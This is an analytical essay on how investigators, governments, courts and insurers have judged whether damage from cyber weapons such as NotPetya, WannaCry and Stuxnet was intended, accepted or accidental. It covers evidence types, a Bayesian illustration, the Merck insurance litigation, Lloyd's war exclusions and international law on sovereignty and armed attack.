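In *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2016) objects that a draft of the paper defines cyber weapons to include both spying and sabotage, and that dividing a weapon into a part that gets in and a part that acts is too simple for modern tools. He also dismissed the fear that people would reuse others' cyber weapons, but WannaCry, built on a leaked exploit, appeared ten months later. His most useful point for judging intent is that targets are often probabilistic. An attacker can aim at everyone who visits a certain website without knowing who they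 are or how many there will be.

NotPetya's operators may have aimed at anyone who used Ukrainian tax software. If so, Maersk's office in Odesa was part of the target group even if none of the operators had thought of Maersk, but the company's computers in Copenhagen were not. The operators could therefore have meant to cause some of the damage to Maersk and merely accepted the rest, or not foreseen it.

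### Seven kinds of evidence

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and a single case can depart from them.

| Evidence | Does it separate accident from acceptance? | Does it separate acceptance from aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Weakly | Moderately |
| Limits on spread | Moderately, in either direction | Fairly well |
| Conditions on the payload | Weakly | Very well |
| Reversibility of the damage | Weakly | Weakly, though it bears on motive |
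| Signs of testing | Moderately | Weakly |
| Reporting back to the operators | Well, if they could still act on the reports | Weakly |
| Later conduct | Moderately | Moderately |

An entry point shows whom the attackers could reach, which is often many more people than they wanted to reach. *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) compares two spying operations. Russian hackers put a backdoor into software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, which gave them access to thousands of organisations. They then disabled almost all of the backdoors without using them and concentrated on a small number of networks. Hackers whom the White House linked to the Chinese government put backdoors on any vulnerable Microsoft Exchange email server they could find, and protected them with passwords that were easy to guess, so criminals could use them too. Both groups had far more access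 than they needed, and what each did with the extra access is better evidence of intent than how it got in.

Limits on spread are nearly as old as malware. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) surveys 18 examples, from a 1982 virus for the Apple II to the spying program Flame in 2012. Some stopped on a set date, some counted their copies and some avoided certain networks. The survey calls a control passive if the program checks its surroundings and acts on the result without outside instructions, and active if a person outside decides and sends it instructions. Hybrid controls combine the two. For example, a program may check the computer it is on to determine whether to request instructions.

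Many of these limits had little to do with sparing bystanders. The Stoned virus of 1987 moved a disk's original start-up record elsewhere on the disk. It skipped disks it had already infected because a second infection would have overwritten that record. The first version of the Conficker worm, in 2008, avoided computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, perhaps because its creators feared their local police. Aitel notes that attackers build elaborate conditions into their tools if only to stay hidden. Stuxnet's limits may have had that purpose too.

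If malware contains a limit on its spread, its operators probably did not want it to spread without limit. It is harder to tell from the limit whether they caused a wider outbreak by accident or accepted the risk of one, because the limit shows both that they saw the danger and that they tried to prevent it. The answer depends largely on whether they could have believed the limit would work. The Melissa virus of 1999 mailed itself to only 50 people from each victim's address book. If every recipient had passed it on to 50 new people, the third round alone would have reached 125,000. Anyone who did this calculation could not have expected a small outbreak. Raymond and colleagues write that Stuxnet's limits failed to work, but even working limits would not have contained it.

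Conditions that restrict when a payload runs are the best evidence of the intended target, because they take the attacker effort and limit what the attack can damage. Stuxnet's makers had to learn the layout of a centrifuge cascade, and they gave up the chance to damage anything else. The condition therefore rules out almost any other target for the sabotage, but it doesn't show whether they foresaw the infections elsewhere. A payload can also show that its makers did not want to do damage. Welchia, a 2003 worm, tried to remove another worm from the computers it entered and install the missing patch.

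Attackers know that analysts read these conditions. Raymond and colleagues point out that if someone had analysed Stuxnet before it broke anything, Iran might have guessed the target and protected it. The makers of Gauss, discovered in 2012, encrypted its payload with a key that the program had to derive from the configuration of the intended computer. Researchers had still not decrypted the payload when the survey appeared. They could tell that Gauss was probably meant for a particular kind of computer, but not which kind or what it would do there.

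Whether victims can recover their files is evidence mainly of motive. Operators who keep a way to unlock files probably want money, while operators of a wiper want destruction. But NotPetya destroyed files in the same way in Kyiv and Copenhagen, so the destruction alone cannot show whether its operators wanted the damage in Copenhagen.

Testing matters because it affects what operators knew before release. If they saw a worm do something in a laboratory, they could hardly call the same behaviour an accident later. Lin, in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, reports that Stuxnet's makers tested it at Dimona, an Israeli nuclear site. Such a test would have taught them a lot about centrifuges, but nothing about how Iranian contractors moved between clients. Adams and colleagues argue that investigators can tell from a tool's stability whether its makers tested it. Stability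 can show that they tested for crashes and coding errors, but how a worm will spread through other people's networks is much harder to test.

If operators learn from a worm's reports that it is accidentally spreading abroad, and they can stop it but do not, they have accepted whatever it does from then on. Flame's operators could have acted on such reports, because they could send a module that wiped Flame from a computer. NotPetya's operators could not recall a copy they had sent. Their M.E.Doc backdoor did report company numbers beforehand, but ESET called it a platform for both espionage and sabotage. Lin makes the general point that only the payload separates an attack from espionage, so a victim who discovers an intrusion usually cannot be certain of its purpose.

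Later conduct is evidence of intent only if the same people were responsible. After WannaCry, a version appeared without the check that had stopped the original. According to SecurityWeek, it supposedly came from the same criminals, because the payment addresses had not changed. But someone had removed the check by editing the finished program, which a stranger could have done without changing the addresses. Even when the group is the same, one episode is weak evidence. Adams and colleagues say that no single misfire proves a state group irresponsible, and that a state's agencies behave differently from each other. The wipers of 2022 are better evidence because there were several. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* describes attackers breaking into hundreds of computers and spreading destructive malware from them to thousands more. The attackers still used malware that spread, but they limited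 how far it could go.

### An illustrative calculation

Investigators can combine clues using Bayes' rule. They start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by the chance of seeing the clue if that explanation were true, and scale the results to add up to one. The numbers below are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

Suppose a worm like NotPetya has damaged companies abroad, and the investigator begins without favoring any of three explanations: the damage was accidental, the operators accepted it, or they intended it. The two clues are that the worm entered through software used in only one country and that the operators could have chosen their victims individually but did not.

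| | Accident | Acceptance | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of a country-specific entry point | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance of an unused ability to choose victims | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The two chances multiplied | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Resulting probability | 13% | 53% | 33% |

Operators who wanted to hurt foreign companies had many other places to start, so this entry point is only half as likely if foreign damage was the aim. The entry point doesn't help distinguish accident from acceptance, but the operators' unused ability to spare foreigners does. Operators who did not want to hurt foreigners would usually have used such a simple way to spare them. Those who wanted the foreign damage had no reason to do so, but they might have used the same ability to single foreigners out, which is why the last figure is only 0.5.

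Together, the clues are four times as likely under acceptance as under accident, but only 1.6 times as likely under acceptance as under aim. They count heavily against an accident but do little to show whether the operators wanted the foreign damage or merely accepted it. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. An investigator who began at 60 percent for accident, 30 for acceptance and 10 for aim would finish at 29, 59 and 12.

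Multiplying the chances assumes that the two clues are independent under any given explanation, so that seeing one makes the other neither more nor less likely. That is doubtful for NotPetya, because the same backdoor gave the attackers both access and a list of companies. A group in a hurry might take the most convenient route into Ukraine and also leave the list unused. Haste would then explain both clues, and multiplying their chances would count it twice.

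The 0.1 is the most questionable number because it rests on the assumption that people who did not want foreign damage would have thought to prevent it. People who never imagined the worm leaving Ukraine had no reason to open the list. Raising the number to 0.3 gives 32 percent for accident, 42 percent for acceptance and 26 percent for aim. Most of the case against an accident therefore depends on how careful one thinks the operators were.

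### Planted clues, bugs and borrowed parts

Attackers can plant evidence. In January 2022, a month before Russia's invasion, hackers attacked Ukrainian government computers with wipers known as WhisperGate and posted messages on official websites to make the attack look Polish. Adamov and Carlsson (*The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, 2025) ran eight standard statistical classifiers on the attack's technical traces to identify which of ten known groups was responsible. Five classifiers ranked Sandworm most likely, one of them at 94 percent, and three ranked Ember Bear most likely, one of them at 92 percent. Both are GRU groups. American prosecutors have charged members of the unit behind Ember Bear.

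So several methods gave wrong answers with high confidence, using the same evidence that led another to the right one. The question there was authorship, which analysts can investigate by comparing an attack with each group's earlier work. To judge intent in the same way, they would need a collection of past attacks labelled with what the operators really intended, and no one has one.

AI may weaken such clues. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that attackers could have an AI system write scripts in another group's style, and that people leave fewer traces when AI does more of the work. Intent would also be harder to infer, because if an AI system wrote a worm's propagation routine, a missing limit might not reflect anyone's decision.

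Some features of malware are harder to fake than others. A ransom note or a stray word in the code is easy to add, but a payload that runs only in one plant spares every other plant, whatever the attackers' reasons. Attackers who expect to be caught also have more to gain from looking restrained than from looking indifferent, so investigators should be most suspicious of signs of restraint that are easy to fake.

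Bugs can look like choices, as WannaCry's shared payment addresses did. A deliberate choice can also be mistaken for a bug. Lin writes that "an error in the program" made the Morris worm copy itself repeatedly onto the same machines, although Morris had deliberately programmed it to do so one time in seven.

The two usual explanations of WannaCry's website check, as a kill switch or as a way to detect analysts, may both be wrong. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds neither satisfactory. He argues that researchers routinely register such domains, so someone was bound to register this one quickly, and that there were much better ways to build a kill switch or detect analysts. His objection assumes that the makers thought the check through, which a team that had just built a worm in three days may not have done.

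Haste could also explain a missing safeguard. Operators who leave out a limit to meet a deadline may never have thought about bystanders, or may have thought about them and gone ahead, and the code would look the same either way.

Different people may also have written different parts of the malware. WannaCry's payload was months older than its propagation routine, so one programmer may have added well-made spreading code to a payload that another had built for small attacks by hand. If so, the care or carelessness in one part is poor evidence about whoever wrote the other, and neither part may reflect the wishes of whoever approved the release.

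The calculation can account for all this by using weaker likelihoods. Suppose there is an even chance that each clue is worthless, because someone planted it or it has an unrelated cause. A worthless clue would be equally likely whatever the operators intended, say with probability 0.5 for the entry point and 0.3 for the unused ability. The likelihoods under accident, acceptance and aim then become 0.55, 0.55 and 0.40 for the entry point, and 0.20, 0.35 and 0.40 for the unused ability. The result is about 24 percent for accident, 42 percent for acceptance and 35 percent for aim.

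Acceptance is still the most likely explanation, but it is now only 1.2 times as likely as aim, and accident is almost twice as likely as before. To make acceptance nine times as likely as aim, an investigator would need another piece of evidence about seven and a half times as likely under acceptance as under aim. A condition that limits where the payload runs can be evidence that strong, as it was for Stuxnet, but NotPetya's payload ran on both Danish and Ukrainian computers.

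## What did governments, courts and insurers do about unclear intent?

Western governments confidently blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, but nobody had shown whether the attackers wanted the damage outside Ukraine, accepted it or failed to foresee it. Officials worded their statements so that they took no position on this question.

### Blaming carelessness

In a four-sentence statement, the White House called NotPetya part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine, which gives a purpose for the attack as a whole. It gave no purpose for the billions of dollars of damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas, saying only that the attack was also "reckless and indiscriminate" and promising "international consequences".

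Britain published a more detailed statement the same day, the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. It listed the primary targets as Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors, and attributed the damage to other European and Russian businesses to the worm's "indiscriminate design". The word "primary" allows for secondary targets, but the Foreign Office named none. Ukraine was also the only country whose sovereignty it accused Russia of disregarding. Britain's cyber security agency thought the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, but the Foreign Office did not say how confident it was about the attack's purpose.

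The British government called NotPetya "indiscriminate", and may have meant only that it did not distinguish a Danish shipping line from a Ukrainian ministry. The word describes WannaCry better, because WannaCry searched the internet for victims and NotPetya did not.

To accuse Russia of attacking American or Danish companies on purpose, the two governments would have needed evidence of what its commanders wanted, and might have had to reveal how they got it. To call the release reckless, they only had to point out that the GRU had let loose a destructive worm it could not recall. The milder accusation probably also spared them some pressure to retaliate. (This is an inference, since neither government explained its choice of words.)

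American officials had used similar language about WannaCry two months earlier. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, blamed North Korea in a newspaper article and called the worm "indiscriminately reckless", according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is 'Directly Responsible'* (2017). At a White House briefing the next morning, he called the attack "careless and reckless" but also said it was "meant to cause havoc and destruction". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because havoc that the attackers intended would not be the result of carelessness. Perhaps he meant that the attackers wanted havoc and did not care where it occurred.

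A reporter asked Bossert how identifying the attackers had allowed him to determine their intent. He replied that the pattern of damage depended on how well the victims had protected their computers, not on the attackers' intent. His answer explains why Britain suffered more than the United States, but not why anyone released the worm. Bossert was also sure that North Korea's government had directed the attack, partly because he believed that everything there happens at its leaders' direction. The security researcher Robert Graham disputed that kind of assumption a few weeks later.

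Another reporter asked whether the administration now regarded an attack on an American company as an attack on the government. Bossert said, "That's not the policy right now, no," and described the announcement as a matter of "simple culpability". No third country has publicly claimed that WannaCry or NotPetya was an armed attack on it, the claim a state would make to justify using force in self-defence.

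### Charges and sanctions

Prosecutors had to be more specific because they were accusing named people of particular crimes. The complaint against Park Jin Hyok over WannaCry, made public in September 2018, charged him with conspiracy to commit computer fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* adds that the Treasury sanctioned Park and his employer, Chosun Expo, the same day.

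In February 2021 prosecutors unsealed an indictment that added two men, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il, and alleged that all three belonged to North Korean military intelligence units. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyberattacks* (2021) describes a conspiracy "for revenge or financial gain" and lists WannaCry under ransomware and extortion. Bossert had told reporters in 2017 that the money was a side benefit.

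The prosecutors' account fits the evidence better, since the group had spent that spring extorting money with earlier versions of WannaCry. But the prosecutors also had a legal reason to emphasize money, because wire fraud means obtaining money or property by deceit. They charged the group's bank thefts as part of the same conspiracy, so they would not have needed to prove what WannaCry was for.

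The US Treasury put sanctions on the GRU in March 2018, citing NotPetya among other attacks. In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of GRU Unit 74455. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), four of them had developed parts of NotPetya. Three American-linked victims had together lost nearly $1 billion: FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express, a large drug manufacturer, and Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals. Heritage Valley lost access to its most important medical computer systems for about a week and to its administrative ones for almost a month.

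One of the charges was intentional damage to a protected computer. Prosecutors would have to prove that the officers meant to cause damage, whereas in Robert Morris's case they had only needed to prove that he meant to get into the computers. They could argue that people who build a wiper intend to destroy data on every computer where it runs, including those of organizations they don't know about, such as Heritage Valley. The defense could reply that the officers meant to damage only computers in Ukraine. No court is known to have heard either argument, because the defendants were living in Russia.

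The Justice Department named several aims for the officers' campaign, including destabilising Ukraine and Georgia and retaliating over the 2018 Winter Olympics. It did not mention punishing foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, so it offered no support for the theory that this was a purpose of NotPetya. In the written announcement, John Demers, the official in charge of national security cases, accused Russia of "wantonly causing unprecedented damage". The Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns* quotes him as saying "unprecedented collateral damage". The added word would make the foreign losses a side effect, but one word in a speech is weak evidence of what the department believed.

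In July 2020 the European Union imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks. They covered Chosun Expo for its part in WannaCry and Unit 74455 for NotPetya. Under the EU's rules, officials judge an attack's severity by its effects, such as the economic loss and the number of member states affected, so they did not need to know whether the attackers had wanted to harm Europe. The rules also allow the EU to sanction a person or organisation without formally holding a state responsible.

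### Iran after Stuxnet

Iran was in the opposite position. The code left little doubt that someone had meant to break its centrifuges, but no government admitted writing it.

In 2010 Iran blocked Stuxnet's control servers and admitted to limited damage. In April 2011 Gholamreza Jalali, the general in charge of Iran's civil defence, blamed the United States and Israel for the worm and accused Siemens of helping them. Iran does not appear to have publicly called Stuxnet an armed attack. It may have wanted to play down the damage, or it may have lacked proof of authorship that would convince other states.

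Claims that Iran took revenge for Stuxnet rest on inference. Hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic between 2011 and 2013, and US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians linked to the Revolutionary Guard. Many writers also attribute to Iran the August 2012 wiper attack that destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. An NSA memo from April 2013, leaked by Edward Snowden, described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, which could include Stuxnet but does not single it out. According to the memo, an attack similar to the one on Aramco had hit Iran's own oil industry in April 2012, which gives Iran a more recent grievance than Stuxnet.

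### Merck's insurers

Governments could describe NotPetya in general terms, but Merck's insurers had to decide whether to pay for the company's losses. Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, with a combined limit of $1.75 billion above a deductible of $150 million. The policies covered corruption of computer data but excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents.

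NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers in 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck sued its insurers in New Jersey in August 2018, and most of them refused to pay later that month. Some settled, but eight were still contesting about $700 million by the time of the appeal, according to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division's ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023).

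The insurers first relied on the security firm Kroll, which had concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. They then argued that any government action showing ill will or a desire to harm is "hostile". If both arguments had succeeded, it would not have mattered whether the GRU had Merck in mind, because a hostile act against Ukraine would still be hostile when it affected Merck in New Jersey.

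The judges never ruled on whether Russia launched the attack, which Merck disputed, but they rejected the insurers' second step, that the exclusion applied. In December 2021 the trial judge held that Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to cover only "traditional forms of warfare". He pointed out that the insurers knew states were launching cyberattacks and had left the wording almost unchanged for years. In May 2023 three appeal judges also ruled for Merck. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly, and the judges held that this one required military action, so it did not apply to an attack on a company that supplied accounting software to civilians, whoever launched it.

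The judges also reviewed older cases about war exclusions. In a 1970 case, a flare dropped by an unidentified aircraft drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and set it on fire. Nobody was trying to burn the plant, but the exclusion applied because the flare was part of a military operation. In a 1922 case, two merchant ships collided while sailing in a wartime convoy. Bad navigation caused the collision, so the court did not treat it as a war loss, even though the ships were together only because of the war.

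On this reasoning, the test is whether the operation that caused the loss was military, and it is irrelevant whether the attackers aimed at the victim. The judges dealt with the test briefly, calling NotPetya a "non-military cyberattack against an accounting software provider". This is the weakest part of the ruling. The attackers used the accounting firm to reach its customers, who were the real targets. The White House had also linked the attack to Russia's part in the ongoing conflict in Ukraine. If the GRU released NotPetya to weaken a country Russia was fighting, an insurer could plausibly argue that it had a military objective. To answer that argument, the judges would have had to consider who released the worm and why.

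*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by the law firm Kennedys, argues on other grounds that the trial ruling was wrong. It says the judge added an undefined idea of "traditional" warfare to the exclusion and ignored the meaning of "hostile". The criticism about "hostile" has some merit, since the exclusion applies to hostile *or* warlike action, in peace as well as war. But the insurers had written the policies, and under New Jersey law any doubt about the meaning counted against them.

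The governments' restraint may have helped Merck. A group of law professors and former government lawyers told the appeal court that "war" and "hostilities" have long meant armed force between states, and that the US government had been careful not to widen those terms to cover cyberattacks. The group could hardly have made that argument if the White House had called NotPetya an armed attack.

One clause in the policies did depend on the attackers' intended target. It covered lost business after a computer failure only if the failure resulted from "a malicious act directed at the NAMED INSURED", meaning Merck. An insurer might have argued that an attack on Ukraine was not directed at Merck. The appeal judges treated the claim as within the policies' basic coverage and did not discuss the point.

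The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the case. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before oral argument, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) reported. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

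### Mondelez v. Zurich

Mondelez, the American maker of Oreo biscuits, sued Zurich in Illinois over the same kind of exclusion. NotPetya had hit 1,700 of the company's servers and 24,000 of its laptops and cost it more than $100 million, according to SC Media. Mondelez's property policy expressly covered damage from "the malicious introduction of machine code", which made it harder for Zurich to argue that nobody had expected the policy to cover malware.

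But Zurich's exclusion was broader than the one in Merck's policies. It covered loss caused "directly or indirectly" by hostile or warlike action, regardless of what else contributed (quoted in Masters, 2022). Zurich could therefore have argued that it did not matter how many company networks the worm had crossed between Kyiv and Mondelez. A jury trial was due to begin in October 2022, but the parties settled that autumn. Zurich's only explanation was that "the parties have mutually resolved the matter," according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*.

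### Insuring bystanders

Insurers responded by rewriting their exclusions. The changes centred on Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors called syndicates insure large risks. In August 2022 Lloyd's told its syndicates that, from March 2023, policies sold specifically for cyber risks had to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks.

The Lloyd's Market Association drafted four model clauses in November 2021. The fourth, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, excludes losses from a state's cyber operation that does major harm to another state's security or essential services, but makes an exception for a "bystanding cyber asset". Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* explains this as property that an attack damages but does not target. The clause itself uses a simpler test, under which a computer is a bystander if it is not in a country that suffered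 such harm.

Suppose a government releases a worm that cripples Ukraine's banks, and the worm spreads to a company with one server in Odesa and another in Copenhagen. The insurer would not pay for damage to the Odesa server, even if the worm reached it by accident. It would pay for damage to the Copenhagen server, even if the attackers had deliberately targeted it, unless Denmark had also suffered major harm. The insurer has to establish where each server was and how badly each country suffered, but not what the attackers intended.

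In January 2023, the Lloyd's Market Association replaced this clause with its *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, which drops the word "bystanding" but keeps the exception. Policies most often use the new version, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023). The new version also leaves out the old clause's exclusion of "retaliatory" cyber operations between certain powerful states, including Russia and the United States. To apply that exclusion, an insurer would have had to show why a state attacked.

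The attacker's purpose still matters in wartime, because the exception for bystanders does not apply to attacks that are part of a war. The 2021 clause excluded operations carried out "in the course of war", while the 2023 clause excludes those carried out "as part of a war" or in immediate preparation for one. The newer wording suggests that an attack has to serve the war in some way, not just coincide with it. If Russia released another NotPetya today, a Danish victim's claim might depend on whether the GRU meant it to help Russia's war in Ukraine. Both clauses also count armed force in a civil war or rebellion as war, so an insurer would not have to prove that two states were fighting.

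In *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), Lloyd's sorted the clauses then in use into numbered types. The table applies the first four to a case where a state's cyberattack has crippled one country, but the policyholder's computers are in another country that is still working normally.

| Type of clause | Attack outside a war | Attack as part of a war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Not covered | Not covered |
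| 3 (includes the 2023 clause) | Covered | Not covered |
| 4 | Covered | Covered, if the computers are outside the warring states |

Lloyd's no longer allows type 4 clauses in policies that start after 2024. A syndicate that wants to cover bystanders in a war must now do so explicitly, for instance in a separate product.

The insurer still has to show that a state was behind the attack. Under the 2021 clause, the main evidence was whether the government of the country where the damaged computer was located had blamed another state. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference and pay nothing. Under the 2023 clause, both sides must consider whatever reasonable evidence is available. Many later versions have no wording on attribution. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), a list of the versions it has assessed, notes that firms using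 versions without this wording must explain to Lloyd's how they expect to handle attribution.

Fighting in the Middle East revived interest in these clauses in early 2026. A March 2026 briefing from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*, describes them as "largely untested" and suggests that an English court might not follow the Merck ruling. The firm adds that many policies sold outside Lloyd's still use war exclusions worded much like those from before the Second World War. Even for the newer clauses, nobody knows how badly or for how long an attack must disrupt a country before the exclusion applies.

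## Does international law care whether the damage was intended?

International law has no general rule that a state is responsible only for harm it intended, though some specific rules do require intent. A government whose people suffer from another state's worm therefore has to decide which rule the other state broke.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out two general conditions for state responsibility in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The conduct must be attributable to the state, meaning that it legally counts as the state's own act, and it must breach one of the state's obligations. The commission left any requirement of fault, such as intention, knowledge or negligence, to the particular rule. The definition of genocide, for example, includes an intent to destroy a group. Where a rule has no such wording,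 what officials intended or knew may not matter.

| Rule | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|
| Respect for another state's sovereignty | No, though Britain denies that this is a separate rule for cyber operations |
| Non-intervention in another state's affairs | Yes, there must be an intent to coerce |
| Armed attack, which permits force in self-defence | Disputed |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks in war | Not directly; the test is whether the attackers could aim the weapon and limit its effects |
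| War crimes by individuals | Usually yes |

### Acts that count as the state's own

Anything that a state's armed forces or intelligence services do in that role is the state's act. *Scenario 23*, in a guide from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), notes that this is true even if the officers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Schmitt's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020) adds that it makes no difference whether a military unit foresaw the consequences of its operation.

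If GRU officers released NotPetya, Russia cannot avoid responsibility for the worm by arguing that they misjudged how far it would spread. If North Korean officials made WannaCry and let it escape from a test, their handling of it would still be North Korea's conduct. If WannaCry's makers were independent hackers, as Robert Graham suggested, a victim would have to show that they acted on North Korea's instructions or under its direction or control. Lawyers disagree about how close that link has to be.

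### Sovereignty and coercion

Schmitt thinks hostile cyber operations are more likely to violate sovereignty than any other rule of international law. He argues that a state violates another state's sovereignty if its operation causes enough harm on that state's territory, even if it didn't intend the harm. He gives the example of spies who only want to map a foreign computer system but unexpectedly damage it. International law generally permits the spying, but the damage could still violate sovereignty.

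States have not agreed how much harm a cyber operation must cause to violate another state's sovereignty. Physical damage clearly counts, and most experts would include a permanent loss of function. The damage to the centrifuges Stuxnet broke would qualify, but the infection of most other computers probably would not, because the worm did little to them. NotPetya's damage in Denmark is a stronger case, at least where Maersk had to replace computers. France, however, counts any effect that another state produces on French territory by digital means.

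A state can also violate another state's sovereignty by interfering with something only governments do, such as collecting taxes, even if it causes no damage. Ukraine might have made this argument about an attack that came through its tax software.

Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that there is no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. On that view, North Korea would not violate British sovereignty by locking English hospitals out of their computers, whether it did so intentionally or not. Schmitt knew of no other state that had publicly taken this position by 2020.

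Non-intervention is different because its definition includes coercion. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not use coercion over matters that another state is free to decide for itself. Schmitt infers that a state breaks this rule only if it intends to take that choice away. In his example, a ransomware attack on a country's only international port is intervention if the attackers want to force the country to ship goods through their own network, but not if they want money.

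NotPetya's purpose therefore affects which legal claims states could make. If the GRU meant to force foreign governments to change their trade policy towards Ukraine, the damage at Maersk's terminals might be part of an unlawful intervention. An intent only to frighten the companies would probably not be enough. If the damage was only spillover, Denmark could still claim a violation of its sovereignty, and it would not need the mission plan that Schouwenberg thought necessary to prove intent. But states have been reluctant to make such claims. Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021), in *Limiting Viral Spread*, found that no state had formally said that NotPetya violated international law.

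It is also unsettled whether a reasonable mistake excuses a state. Schmitt considers a state that lawfully retaliates against another state's computers but also disables some in a third country. If it should have known that this would happen, it has violated the third country's sovereignty. If it had good reason to think otherwise, lawyers disagree. Schmitt would still hold it responsible, because otherwise the third country would have to bear the cost of someone else's mistake with no right to compensation. He thinks this argument gets stronger as states give up control over their operations, so it applies with particular force to worms and autonomous weapons. (A state facing a grave and imminent peril has more room. If it has no other way to protect an essential interest, it may harm an uninvolved state, but not seriously impair that state's own essential interests.)

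### Can an accident be an armed attack?

A state may use force in self-defence only against an "armed attack", so it may respond to an accident this way only if an accident can count as one. *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law* explains that this term is separate from "attack" in the law of armed conflict, which means a particular kind of military operation during a war.

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the fullest guide to how these rules apply to cyber operations. It is an unofficial document written by experts in their personal capacity. Schmitt directed the project, so his articles are not independent support for its conclusions.

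The experts agreed that an operation's "scale and effects" determine whether it is an armed attack, a test they took from the Nicaragua case. Schmitt (2017), in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law*, calls the test accurate but of little practical use. Significant injury or physical damage clearly meets it. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, some of the experts think severe disruption of a country's critical infrastructure would also meet it, even if nothing was destroyed.

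Most of the experts thought intention was irrelevant. If one country's spies accidentally wrecked another country's power grid, the majority would call it an armed attack if the damage was severe enough. They took the same view of damage that spills over into a third country, which could then defend itself even though nobody had targeted it. A minority thought intention should count.

The majority's position is easier to apply, since a victim can see the damage long before it can find out what the attackers wanted. It could let a country go to war over an accident, but this is less likely because force in self-defence must also be necessary, meaning that nothing short of force would deal with the problem. A military response would rarely meet that condition if a worm has already done its damage and its makers never intended it.

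Some governments consider intent. Harold Koh, then legal adviser to the US State Department, included "effects and intent" among the factors for deciding whether a cyber operation is a use of force. Most lawyers treat only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, but the United States treats every use of force as one.

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that if a state defends itself lawfully but unintentionally affects a third state's networks, those effects are an unlawful use of force. On the usual view, the third state could then complain of a breach but could not necessarily respond with force. Margulies also argues for a duty to take feasible precautions against such spillover, though he accepts that this is not yet settled law.

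### The mines in the Persian Gulf

The International Court of Justice gave intention more weight than the Tallinn majority did. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), it ruled on the US Navy's attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War. The United States said it had acted in self-defence after Iranian attacks on shipping. Among other incidents, it cited a mine explosion that damaged the *Bridgeton*, a US-flagged tanker. The court found no proof that whoever laid the mine had the specific intention of harming that ship or other American vessels.

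The court reasoned similarly about a missile that hit another American-flagged tanker, the *Sea Isle City*, in Kuwaiti waters. The United States said Iran had fired it from more than 100 kilometres away. The court thought that nobody could have aimed it at that particular ship from that distance, and that someone had merely programmed it to hit a target in the area.

A naval mine is a close physical parallel to a worm and to an autonomous weapon. The crew that lays it chooses the place and the trigger, then leaves. The mine explodes when a ship sets it off, and the crew doesn't control which ship that is. A mine cannot copy itself or search for targets, so the crew can better predict where it will do harm. But even if investigators prove who laid it, they may not know which ships the crew hoped to sink.

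If the court's reasoning applied to all such weapons, a state could avoid an accusation of armed attack by using weapons not aimed at anyone in particular. That would be strange, because someone who mines a busy shipping lane has at least accepted that the mines may hit passing ships.

The judgment may not establish a general rule that an armed attack must have a chosen victim, because lawyers can also read it as a decision about weak evidence. Iran was at war with Iraq, so the mine could have been meant for other ships, and the evidence that Iran had laid it was also in dispute. When the court later considered a mine that damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, it did not demand proof of a specific intention. It said that the mining of a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence, but found the evidence of Iran's responsibility inconclusive.

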